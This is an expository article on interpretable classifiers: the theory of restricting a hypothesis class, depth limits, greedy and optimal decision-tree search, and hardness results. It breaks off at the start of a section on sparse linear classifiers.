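# Interpretable hypothesis classes: shallow decision trees, sparse linear classifiers and what they leave out

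## Requiring a classifier to be interpretable

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, such as "disease" or "no disease" to a medical scan, or "will repay" or "will default" to a loan application. A program learns the rule from examples whose labels are already known. The rule is often a formula with so many parts that nobody can follow how it produces its answers, which is a problem for a doctor or a bank that is accountable for the decision. One solution is to decide in advance which rules people can understand and let the program choose only among those.

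Classifiers required to be interpretable are usually small decision trees or sparse linear classifiers. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the input, in which each result leads to another test or to a label. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. It is sparse if most of the weights are zero. Researchers sometimes also accept a more complicated classifier if a small tree or a sparse linear classifier approximates it well.

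### Risk and the hypothesis class

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with an example about papayas. Someone tastes some papayas and records the colour, softness and taste of each. The records form the training sample, S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), where each input x holds the colour and softness of one papaya and each label y records whether it tasted good. The learner must use S to produce a classifier h that predicts whether an untasted papaya will taste good.

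Learning theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one data distribution D, which fixes how often each combination of input and label occurs in the population. The risk of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case:

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The learner does not know D, so it cannot compute this number. It can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of the m training examples that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the classifier with the smallest empirical risk.

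The learner chooses from a hypothesis class, H, which is always a small part of all conceivable classifiers. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs, and two to the power of a million ways of labelling them. A learner free to choose any of these labellings could memorise the sample and answer at random on every other input. Every learning method therefore restricts H in some way, and requiring interpretability restricts it further.

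### One function, several written forms

People read a classifier in a written form, and one function can have many written forms. For example, two neural networks with different weights may give the same answer on every input. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) formalizes this distinction between a function and its written forms. It defines a representation language as a set of strings and uses a scheme to map each string to a function. Two strings are equivalent if they map to the same function.

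Equivalent forms of a classifier can differ greatly in readability. For example, the rule "answer yes if at least three of these five yes-or-no features hold" is easy to apply, but *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) reports that a decision tree trained on it has 19 tests. A path through the tree can stop once it has met three yeses or three noes. This can happen in 20 orders, so the tree has 20 leaves, and a two-way tree with 20 leaves has 19 tests. Reordering the tests does not shrink the tree, since the five features play identical roles. Written as an AND of ORs, the usual format for logical rules, the same function takes 13 clauses with 29 entries. *BoolXLLM* (2026) repeats the example to argue for a language with "at least k of these" as a basic operator, which expresses the whole rule in a single term.

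The rule is also a linear classifier, with five weights of 1 and a threshold of 3, so whether it counts as interpretable depends on which form someone presents. With a limit of four tests per path, no tree could represent the rule, because some inputs require checking all five features.

### The approved subset

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes how researchers often claim that a class of models, such as sparse linear models or lists of if-then rules, is interpretable and then present an algorithm that finds good models within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this practice reasonable as far as it went, but said that it rests on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". It leaves open whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical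 examples.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) model this practice mathematically. They assume that somebody can judge whether each classifier in a class H is interpretable, without defining interpretability themselves, and they call the set of approved classifiers H_I. They then compare empirical risk minimisation over H_I with empirical risk minimisation over H. Any difference in risk between the two results is the statistical disadvantage or benefit of requiring interpretability.

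In this framework, the members of H are written forms, so that the judge can approve one form of a classifier and reject another. For example, the judge can reject the tree with 19 tests but approve the same classifier written as "at least three of five". Requiring a readable form can also make a good classifier harder to compute, which is a drawback of the restriction.

Dziugaite and her co-authors use H_I for several quite different classes. If H is a set of decision trees, H_I may contain those below some size or depth. If H is a set of neural networks with varying numbers of layers, H_I may contain those without a hidden layer, which are linear predictors. In both cases, anyone can check whether a classifier belongs to H_I by looking at its written form.

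Their example from image classification uses software that highlights the regions of a picture that most influence a network's output. One could define H_I as the set of networks for which a group of human annotators, shown the highlights on some set-aside pictures, would find the regions sensible. The theory requires only that H_I be a definite subset of H, which it is, even though nobody could write a formula for it.

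Another example is the class of all classifiers whose predictions a sparse linear classifier approximates with high probability. A classifier in this class can itself be arbitrarily complicated. Whether it belongs depends on the data distribution, since a simple model may match a complicated one very well on the cases that occur and badly on those that do not.

In all of these cases, the judgement may depend on the task, the audience, the data distribution if someone knows it, or held-out data, but not on the training sample. If a classifier is fixed before the sample is drawn, the mean of its empirical risk over repeated samples equals its true risk. This generally fails for a classifier chosen using the sample, and the authors' comparison of H with H_I likewise requires an H_I that does not depend on the sample. A team that trains a tree of depth 3, dislikes its error rate and then decides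 that depth 6 is readable after all has broken this condition, even if it sincerely changed its mind. Judgements that do use the sample raise a separate problem, which the authors leave open.

They admit that two approaches to interpretability fall outside the model. The first allows for people disagreeing about whether a classifier is interpretable, in which case a yes-or-no verdict may be the wrong representation. This omission is in slight tension with their remark that H_I can depend on the audience, because the framework lets the audience vary between applications but requires its members to agree within each one. The second approach judges interpretability prediction by prediction. Their framework judges only the classifier as a whole, not its prediction for a single patient or loan applicant.

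Dziugaite and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their results are about arbitrary subsets, and so we learn nothing about interpretability from them. They reply that when interpretability acts as a constraint, whatever is true of constraints in general is true of it too. That is correct, but it also limits the approach, because the same theorems would hold if the judge approved classifiers at random. The framework can help determine how much accuracy is lost under a chosen restriction, but not whether people understand the approved classifiers.

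Other authors put more into the requirement. For Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an interpretable model obeys constraints specific to its domain that make it easier for people to understand. Their general recipe is to minimise

average loss on the sample + C · (interpretability penalty),

subject to a hard interpretability constraint. The hard constraint does the work of H_I. The penalty adds something that H_I lacks, a way of preferring the simpler of two permitted models, with the constant C setting how much accuracy to give up for it. They warn that a solution may still not be interpretable enough to use. They also tie the constraint to the kind of data: few features is a sensible demand for a table of patient records, but hardly anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it looked at only a few pixels. *An Interpretable Deep Learning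 Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) applies the idea to an industry. Domain experts draw up a list of constraints, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets every one. That is H_I with the judge named.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, think the field needs a definition of interpretability, and call research that lacks one ill-posed. Under their definition, a function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input into the user's terms and letting the user work out the answer. Interpretability is therefore relative to a user, and it comes in degrees, since the two results may agree on some inputs and not on others. A complete check for a picture of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels covers 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) inputs, and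 Barbiero and colleagues need further assumptions about the structure of the data to reduce this number. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) takes the same position, and includes the user's ability to predict the model's outputs among its formal criteria. Such definitions specify what the judge should look for, whereas H_I uses only the judge's verdict, which is why it combines so easily with existing learning theory.

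### Why trees and linear models

None of this singles out trees or linear classifiers. Their reputation for interpretability is older than the theory and comes largely from practice. Breiman (2001), who helped develop the standard method for growing decision trees, wrote that linear regression gives a fairly interpretable picture of how inputs relate to an output, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He supported the grade with an anecdote. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials in Colorado, grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing, and showed it to the assembled judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

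The anecdote doesn't justify an A+ for the model as a whole. The tree was large, the judge had understood one split in it, and nothing in the anecdote suggests that anyone in the room could have traced all of its predictions.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three things people mean when they call a model transparent. His terms can describe what the judge had and had not understood.

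A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. In this sense, a sparse linear model is more interpretable than a dense one. Lipton noticed that for trees, simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole tree or to the work needed for one prediction, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests, but any one prediction uses only ten, so whether it is simulatable depends on whether the reader wants to examine the whole tree or only compute a prediction.

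A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Breiman's judge had such explanations. The inputs must themselves be meaningful, so a short model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable. Lipton also warned against taking the parts at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

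Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Lipton wrote that for linear models we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but he saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. A person could understand a training method in this way and still be unable to read the model it produces.

From these distinctions Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He conceded that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thought human capacity was limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Practitioners have responded by capping model size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a recent comparison of methods,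 still sorts models by Lipton's three senses and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. *ClassificationTree*, the tree learner in the InterpretML programming library, has a default maximum depth of three. Such a cap keeps a tree simulatable but does not make it more decomposable, because the features it tests can still be meaningless.

### Two paradigms

If small trees and small linear models are both good examples of interpretable models, one would expect them to share something that makes them so, but Lipton's analysis leaves open what it is. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) looked for this common feature and found very little. He considered only what he calls functional interpretability, a person's grasp of the function that a trained model computes over all its inputs, and set aside whether that function is true to the world. In his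 account, this grasp must show in abilities that people can teach and check, such as predicting how the output changes when an input changes, or anticipating the model's general behaviour without calculation.

He lists several properties that make linear models easier to interpret. The graph is a flat surface, which one can draw if there are only one or two inputs. Each weight gives the strength of one input's effect, and these effects add up without interacting. The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point.

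A tree's output jumps at the splits and stays flat in between, and its behaviour in one region is no guide to its behaviour in the next. A tree is easier to interpret because it cuts the input space into boxes, the sequence of splits leading to each box is a short description of that box, and the prediction comes from a chain of two-way decisions. The reader starts from the whole partition and works down to the value in each box, whereas with a linear model the reader can start from one weight and build up. Only constant functions, which give the same output for every input, belong to both families.

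Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability, one in which people grasp the form of the function and another in which they grasp the form of a partition. He tests this on multivariate adaptive regression splines, a hybrid method that combines linear pieces with tree-like splits. Its complexity measure adds a penalty for the number of variables to a penalty for the number of splits, and he finds no theoretical reason to give the two any particular relative weight. The penalty term in Rudin and colleagues' formulation has the same problem, at least where the learner must choose between models of different kinds.

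He also writes that trees need a size limit, whereas linear models intrinsically do not overfit, that is, do not fit chance patterns in the sample. The claim about linear models seems too strong, because a linear model with as many weights as there are training cases can usually fit the sample exactly. Elsewhere in the same article he makes the weaker claim that they do not overfit to the same extent as trees, which is correct.

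Räz analysed models that predict a number, and he notes that classification still needs separate treatment. His best point about linear models is that knowing a feature's effect at one point tells you its effect everywhere, because a one-unit change in the feature always moves the output by the same amount. This holds for a linear classifier's score but not for its decision, which changes only if the score crosses the threshold. A small rise in income changes the decision for an applicant just below the threshold, but not for one far below it.

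Räz argues against the yes-or-no judgement that H_I requires. Small trees are interpretable and huge ones are not, but a sharp category would need a definition of "small", so he prefers to say that interpretability falls as the tree grows. He also does not think there is a single scale on which to place the cutoff. Interpretability varies with the number of inputs, the size of the model, the curvature allowed in each input's effect, and the order and complexity of the interactions between inputs, and these trade off against one another. A small tree can contain interactions among many features and remain easy to read because each interaction is only a chain of two-way choices.

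This objection is sound against any claim that H_I captures what interpretability is. It is weaker against using H_I to study constraints, because learning theory only requires a fixed cut-off, even if the choice is arbitrary. A bank could therefore approve all trees of depth at most 3 and all linear classifiers with at most five nonzero weights. But these cut-offs would be conventions, set separately for each family, and the bank would have no grounds for saying that a tree of depth 3 and a classifier with five weights are equally easy to understand.

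### Global and local interpretability

Räz's notion is global, meaning that it concerns a classifier's behaviour over all inputs. Local interpretability is understanding a classifier's decision on one input and on small changes to that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the contrast with an astronomer who wants to know which features govern how galaxies form in general and someone who wants to know why a particular loan application failed. They suggest that global understanding matters for science and detecting bias, and local understanding for justifying a single decision.

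The decision tree is the usual example of a globally interpretable model. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives it as an example because a reader can learn the model's general behaviour by examining the nodes. The path that one case takes from root to leaf also provides a local explanation, and InterpretML accordingly has separate functions for explaining the tree and its individual predictions. In principle, someone who understands the whole tree can work out any single decision. Räz thinks that, other things being equal, a global grasp of a model is preferable to local explanations of an opaque one.

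However, a classifier can be locally interpretable without being globally interpretable, and vice versa. Lipton points out, for example, that a map of the pixels that most influence an image classifier holds only for the picture at hand, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares the two kinds of interpretability using computational complexity. For a given kind of explanation, a class of models is more locally interpretable if computing the explanation for one input is strictly easier than computing its global counterpart, and more globally interpretable if the reverse holds. Both cases occur, as do ties. The work a computer must do is at best a rough guide to the work a person must do, but these results are enough to show that neither kind of interpretability guarantees the other.

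H_I uses the global notion by construction, because the judge approves or rejects a classifier as a whole. A limit on depth caps the number of tests behind any one decision, but it does not guarantee that those tests are the shortest reason for the decision. In the tree for "at least three of five", an input in which only the first, second and fifth features hold goes through all five tests before it reaches its label, although those three features are enough to determine it.

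## Decision trees of limited depth

Limiting a decision tree's depth helps keep it readable. The functions a tree of a given depth can represent depend on which tests it may use, and finding the best tree within the depth limit is a hard search problem.

### Depth, leaves and path length

In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test and each leaf holds a label. The first internal node is the root, and the tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. He and Little (2025) found in *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time* that definitions of a decision tree vary even within machine learning, though most share these parts.

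One can also measure a tree by its number of leaves. If every test has two results, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes, so limiting the leaves also limits the tests. Another measure is average path length, the average number of tests applied to a case drawn from the data distribution.

These measures can differ on which of two trees is simpler. For the rule "yes if all ten of these features hold", a tree can test the features one at a time and output no at the first that fails. This tree has 11 leaves and depth 10, and no tree for the rule is shallower, because an input with all ten features needs ten tests. If all inputs are equally likely, half of them stop after the first test and half of the rest after the second, so the average path is just under two tests. The parity of four features is yes if an odd number of them hold. Every input needs all four tests, so the parity tree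 has depth 4, 16 leaves and an average path of 4. A depth limit of 4 permits the parity tree and excludes the ten-feature tree, while a limit of 11 leaves does the opposite.

Average path length also depends on the population. Where nearly everyone has all ten features, the ten-feature tree has an average path length close to 10. A limit on average path length could therefore admit a tree at one hospital and exclude the same tree at another. Limits on depth or number of leaves avoid this problem because both can be counted from the written tree.

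Researchers differ over which measure to limit. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on the number of leaves, partly because users in an earlier study rated deep trees as easier to interpret than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. Most of the programs they compare also take a depth limit.

### How many shallow trees there are, and what they cannot compute

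Suppose there are p yes-or-no features and each node tests one of them. A full tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 internal nodes, each with p possible tests, and 2^d leaves, each with two possible labels. The number of trees is therefore at most

p^(2^d − 1) · 2^(2^d).

This count overstates the number of different classifiers, because many trees compute the same function. With 20 features and depth 3, it is 20⁷ · 2⁸, or about 3.3 × 10¹¹. Each further level squares the count and multiplies the result by p, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ trees at depth 4 and 9 × 10⁴⁹ at depth 5. Even the depth-5 count is tiny compared with the number of ways to label the million possible inputs, which has more than 300,000 digits.

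Parity is a simple example of a function that shallow trees cannot compute. Consider the parity of d + 1 binary features. A tree of depth d tests at most d features on any path, so at least one feature is untested at every leaf. Changing that feature changes the parity but not the leaf. The inputs at each leaf therefore form pairs with opposite correct labels, and the leaf gives both inputs in a pair the same label. If all inputs are equally likely, every tree of depth d mislabels exactly half of them.

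The majority rule on 2k − 1 features outputs yes if at least k of them hold, and a decision tree needs depth 2k − 1 to compute it. Any such tree has a path on which the first k − 1 features tested hold and the next k − 1 do not. The count is then tied, so the tree must also test the last feature. For k = 3, this is the "at least three of five" rule, which needs depth 5.

Unlike parity, a majority is easy to approximate. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree that tests three of the five features and predicts their majority value is right on 13 of every 16 inputs. No tree of depth 4 does better, because a fourth test either confirms the answer that was already ahead or produces a tie. The accuracy lost to a depth limit depends heavily on the function that the data follow. A limit of 4 loses no accuracy for the parity of four features, about 19 percentage points for a majority of five and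 50 points for the parity of five.

### What a node may test

A limit on a decision tree's depth is meaningful only if the permitted tests are also specified. If a node could use any yes-or-no question about the input, every classifier would be a tree of depth 1, because the tree's single test could be the classifier itself.

The usual test compares one feature with a threshold, as in "income at most 30,000". Such tests divide the input space into boxes, so a tree can follow a slanted boundary only as a staircase, as He and Little point out. They also consider nodes that compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, which often gives smaller and more accurate trees. "At least three of five" then needs only one node, which adds up the five features and compares the total with 3. But this node is itself a linear classifier, and limiting the tree's depth doesn't limit how many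 weights the node uses.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) proposes a less drastic extension. Each node still tests a single feature, but it passes the feature's value through a learned curve and sends the case left if the result is at or below zero. One node could, for example, separate patients with very low or very high blood pressure from everyone in between, which would take an ordinary tree two threshold tests. On a toy dataset with two features, an ordinary tree needs six tests and depth 4 to label every point correctly, while a tree with curves needs two tests and depth 2.

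Upadhya and Cohen prove that trees with curves can represent everything that threshold trees can, with no more nodes. They also prove that the difference in the number of nodes can be arbitrarily large. If the label alternates between yes and no along one feature, a threshold tree needs more nodes for each additional alternation, while a tree with curves needs only a fixed number because a curve can cross zero as many times as necessary.

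They argue that these trees remain interpretable because a reader can look at a plot of each curve, and that repeated tests of one feature along a path obscure its effect. This is plausible for a curve with two crossings, but their second theorem relies on curves with arbitrarily many, and a curve with fifty crossings still counts as one node. The depth of such a tree is therefore a poor measure of how much a person has to read, and comparing the tree with a threshold tree of equal depth does not compare equally simple models.

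The curves make no difference if the features are all yes-or-no, because two values can be separated in only one way. The depth limits for parity and majority therefore also hold for these trees. They don't hold for a version in which a node may use two features at once. Such a node can test whether exactly one of two features is true, so a tree of depth d can compute the parity of 2d features.

Numeric features also enlarge the class at a fixed depth, since each has many possible thresholds. Most programs that search for the best tree require yes-or-no features and treat each threshold as a separate feature. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) converts a credit dataset with 23 features into one with 758 this way. With 758 features, the bound on the number of trees at depth 3 is about 4 × 10²².

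### Greedy splitting

CART and C4.5, the long-established programs for learning trees, choose one test at a time. C4.5 uses information gain, which relies on entropy as a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are. If a share q of the cases in a group have the label yes, the entropy is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture of two labels and 0 if all labels agree. For every feature, the program splits the training cases into those with and without the feature and averages the entropies of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. The information gain is the entropy before the split minus this average. The program puts the feature with the largest gain at the root, then repeats the procedure within each group. It stops when a group has only one label or the path reaches the depth limit, and it gives each leaf the most common label among its cases.

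The procedure is fast because it never revises a choice, but this can also make it fail. In the eight training cases below, the label is yes if exactly one of A and B holds, and the third feature, C, matches the label in six cases.

| A | B | Label | Cases without C | Cases with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

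Each label has four cases, so the entropy at the root is 1. Splitting on A or B leaves two cases of each label on both sides, so either split has zero gain. Splitting on C gives two groups, each with a 3-to-1 mix of labels and an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. The greedy program therefore puts C at the root. With a depth limit of 2, it can add one more test on each side, but neither A nor B removes the error on either side, so the finished tree mislabels two of the eight cases. A tree that tests A and then B also has depth 2 and makes no errors. The greedy program can match it only at depth 3, with six leaves instead of four.

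The failure can be much worse if the label still depends on A and B but there are many features like C, each agreeing with the label only slightly more often than chance. Each of these decoys has a small gain and A and B have none, so the greedy program uses its whole depth on decoys and does little better than a coin toss. Babbar and colleagues prove that for any depth limit, there are data distributions on which greedy splitting stays near 50% accuracy while their own method comes close to 100%.

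On real data, greedy trees are usually only slightly less accurate than optimal ones. Babbar and colleagues cite two comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate. One of these also found gaps of up to 10 points on some datasets, so the difference in a particular application may be much larger than the average.

### Searching for the best tree

An optimal method judges the tree as a whole. GOSDT, a program that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for the tree that minimises

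share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of leaves),

and it can do so under a depth limit. This is the recipe of Rudin and colleagues, with the depth limit as the hard constraint and the leaf count as the penalty. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

The search uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. Once the program has chosen a test for the root, the best subtree for the cases on one side does not depend on the subtree for the other side. The lowest cost for a group of cases with r levels left is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

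- the cost of a single leaf, which is λ plus the errors that the leaf makes as a share of all training cases;
- the lowest total, over all features, of the best costs for the two resulting groups with r − 1 levels left.

Testing feature A and then feature B produces the same groups as testing B and then A, so the program can store each subproblem's solution and reuse it. With k yes-or-no features and depth d, there can still be up to (2k)^d subproblems, which is 10¹⁰ for 50 features and depth 5.

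Branch and bound avoids solving most subproblems. For each subproblem, the program keeps an upper bound, which is the cost of the best solution found so far, and a lower bound, below which the cost cannot fall. If the lower bounds for the subproblems under one test add up to more than the upper bounds for those under another, the program discards the first test because it cannot be the best.

In the eight-case example, let λ be 0.05. The tree that tests A and then B has no errors and four leaves, so its penalized error is 0.20. Suppose the program has found this tree and next tries C at the root. Each side of C contains four cases, one of which has a different label from the other three. Making one side a single leaf would add 0.05 + 1/8 = 0.175 to the penalized error, and splitting it further would add at least 0.10, because it would then have at least two leaves. The two sides together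 therefore add at least 0.20, which cannot improve on the existing tree, so the program rejects C at the root without examining any subtrees below it.

The optimal tree depends on λ. Between 0.125 and 0.25, the penalty for the two extra leaves outweighs the two errors they remove, so the optimal tree is the single test on C that the greedy program chose first. Above 0.25, the penalty for the leaf that this test adds also outweighs the errors it removes, so the optimal tree is a single leaf. A tree is optimal only for a stated penalty, on the training sample and within a stated set of trees.

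He (2025), in *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, complains that many papers on optimal trees never precisely define the set of trees to be searched, and prove that their bounds are valid without proving that the search covers every tree. An experiment gives the complaint some support. He ran Quant-BnB and ConTree, two programs for numeric features that are both meant to find the tree with the fewest errors at a given depth, and they returned trees with clearly different numbers of errors on the same data. At least one program must have missed the best tree, unless they were solving different problems. He suspects Quant-BnB, because a function in its code for counting the possible trees conflicts with a lower bound derived in the paper.

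### Exact near the root, greedy near the leaves

SPLIT, the method of Babbar and colleagues, concentrates its most intensive search near the root, where the choice of test matters most. They examined the Rashomon sets of several datasets, here all trees within a small margin of the best objective, and found that the tests in these trees generally looked more like greedy choices the closer they were to the leaves. A bad test near a leaf does less harm than one at the root because it affects only a few cases instead of all of them, and little depth remains below it to be wasted.

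With a depth limit of 5, SPLIT might search the top two levels exactly. For each combination of tests in those levels, it fills in the remaining three levels greedily and treats the loss of this greedy completion as the exact loss of the subproblem. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, so SPLIT doesn't need to search the lower levels at this stage. After choosing the best top two levels, it discards the greedy parts and runs an exact search on each group of cases those levels produce. These searches take less computation because they involve fewer cases and only three levels.

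In the eight-case example, an exact search of one level is enough to find the best tree. With A at the root, the greedy program chooses B on both sides and makes no errors. SPLIT would compare this with the two errors made with C at the root and choose A, even though splitting on A alone gives no information gain.

With k features and a depth limit of d, SPLIT's speedup over exact search grows roughly as k to the power (d − 1)/2, which is k² at depth 5. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results on test data. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, chooses each test by trying every feature and completing the tree greedily below it. It usually took about a second, and its running time grows only as k². SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT if the penalty is high enough to leave only a tiny tree, but then every method finishes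 in about a second.

SPLIT guarantees a training objective at least as good as that of a greedy tree grown by information gain under the same constraints, but it does not guarantee an optimal tree. In the experiments, its trees were nearly always within a small margin of the optimum.

### Numeric features and larger datasets

Turning every threshold on a numeric feature into a yes-or-no feature makes exact search very slow, and keeping only a few thresholds can exclude the best tree. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) introduces ConTree, which searches numeric features directly. ConTree can skip some thresholds because neighbouring ones divide the cases almost identically. Suppose the best tree with a threshold at 40 makes 12 more errors than the best tree found so far. Moving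 one case to the other side can remove at most one error, so ConTree skips any threshold that moves 12 cases or fewer, since it cannot lead to an improvement.

Brita and colleagues tested ConTree on 16 datasets. At depth 3 it was on average 63 times as fast as Quant-BnB and never needed more than about two and a quarter minutes. At depth 4 it finished within four hours on 12 datasets. Each added level makes the search take much longer. On a dataset with 10,430 cases and ten features, it took 0.1 seconds at depth 2, 24 seconds at depth 3 and 70 minutes at depth 4. Much of this time can go into proving that no better tree exists. On a dataset of possible pulsars, the depth-4 search did not finish in four hours, but in 191 seconds ConTree found a tree provably within one percentage point of the best training accuracy.

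On test data, ConTree's depth-3 trees were on average 5% more accurate than CART's and 0.7% more accurate than optimal trees built from a coarse set of thresholds. Most of the improvement over CART thus came from searching for the whole tree, and little from considering every threshold. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons with a smaller gap of 1 to 2 points, so the average gap depends on the choice of datasets and limits.

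Tu and Fan reduce the data instead. Their program keeps at most 20 yes-or-no features at a time and merges cases that have the same label and the same values for those features into one weighted case. Merging does not change which tree is best for those features, and it made the search up to 121 times as fast. The program then keeps the features that its best tree uses, replaces the others and searches again. Each completed search finds the best tree for its 20 features, but the program may never try the right 20 together.

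They gave each method ten minutes on five datasets with 230 to 758 yes-or-no features. STreeD, the exact program they built on, returned no tree beyond depth 4 when it had to consider all features. The reduced version returned a tree in every run up to depth 7. But average training accuracy rose only from 80.1% at depth 4 to 81.0% at depth 7, and test accuracy was highest at depth 3 on two datasets, depth 4 on two and depth 5 on one. On these datasets, limiting depth to keep the trees readable would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

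### Hardness results and their assumptions

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the smallest decision tree that fits the data perfectly, with size measured by path lengths, is NP-complete. If a method could always solve this problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size), then every problem in the large class NP could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved this.

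Later work allows the learner some error. *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) cites a 1989 result by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler as the best known general guarantee. If some tree of size s labels the data correctly, the 1989 algorithm finds a tree with few errors in time n^O(log s), where n is the number of features. The tree it returns may be larger than s.

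Koch and colleagues asked how far anyone could improve on this. They showed how to turn Set-Cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, into a tree-learning problem. A fast tree learner would therefore solve hard cases of Set-Cover quickly. To conclude that there is no such learner, they needed to assume that Set-Cover is hard, and for most of their results they derived this from the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three entries per clause can be true. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, even one that uses random choices, needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Under this assumption they proved that:

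- learning a tree takes more than polynomial time, at least about n^(log log s);
- learning takes n^Ω(log s) time if the learner must return a tree no larger than s;
- deciding whether a function has a tree of depth d, or is far from every such tree, takes time exponential in some power of d.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation on 26 October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered it two days later on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) noted that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is now the number of variables. This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. The Czech news site Root.cz reported, in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, that the proof assistant Lean had checked the proof and that P versus NP is unaffected.

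All three lower bounds have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, since the translation from Set-Cover remains valid and refuting the hypothesis has not yielded a correspondingly fast way to learn trees. Koch and colleagues also derived an n^Ω(log s) bound for the version in which the learner may return a larger tree. This bound assumes a conjecture about approximating Set-Cover rather than the refuted hypothesis. But their evidence for the conjecture consisted of results that depend on that hypothesis, so there is less reason to believe the conjecture now than in 2022.

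Two older bounds ruled out polynomial-time learning under other assumptions. Alekhnovich and colleagues assumed in 2009 that satisfiability problems have no randomized subexponential algorithm. The new algorithm refutes this too if "subexponential" covers any time below exponential, but it is too slow to do so if the term means exp(n^c) for some constant c below 1. Hancock and colleagues assumed in 1996 only that there is no randomized quasipolynomial algorithm, which would have to be much faster still. The new algorithm does not refute that assumption, so their result that no polynomial-time learner can always return a tree close to the smallest possible size still stands.

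In all of these lower bounds, the size or depth of the tree may grow with the problem. According to He, finding the best tree takes polynomial time if the depth or the number of tests is fixed. He and Little give an algorithm that needs on the order of K! · N · M^K steps for N cases and K tests chosen from M possible ones, but this does not guarantee a practical running time. With 1,000 cases and ten numeric features, there can be about 10,000 possible tests, and a full tree of depth 3 uses seven, which makes about 5 × 10³⁴ steps. ConTree finishes in minutes at this depth because its bounds eliminate nearly all of the work on the datasets tried so far, but no theorem ensures that they will do so on other datasets.

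## Linear classifiers with few nonzero weights

In symbols, a linear classifier with weights w₁, …, wₚ and threshold t outputs yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ ≥ t.

The class with limit k contains every such classifier with at most k nonzero weights. It overlaps with the class of shallow trees, but neither contains the other. The rule "at least three of five" is linear but needs a deep tree. The rule "exactly one of A and B" needs only a tree of depth 2, but no linear classifier computes it. A linear classifier for this rule would have to output no when neither feature holds, so t must be positive, and yes when only one holds, so each weight must be at least t. The two weights then add up to more than t, so the classifier wrongly outputs yes when both features hold.

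### Counting nonzero weights

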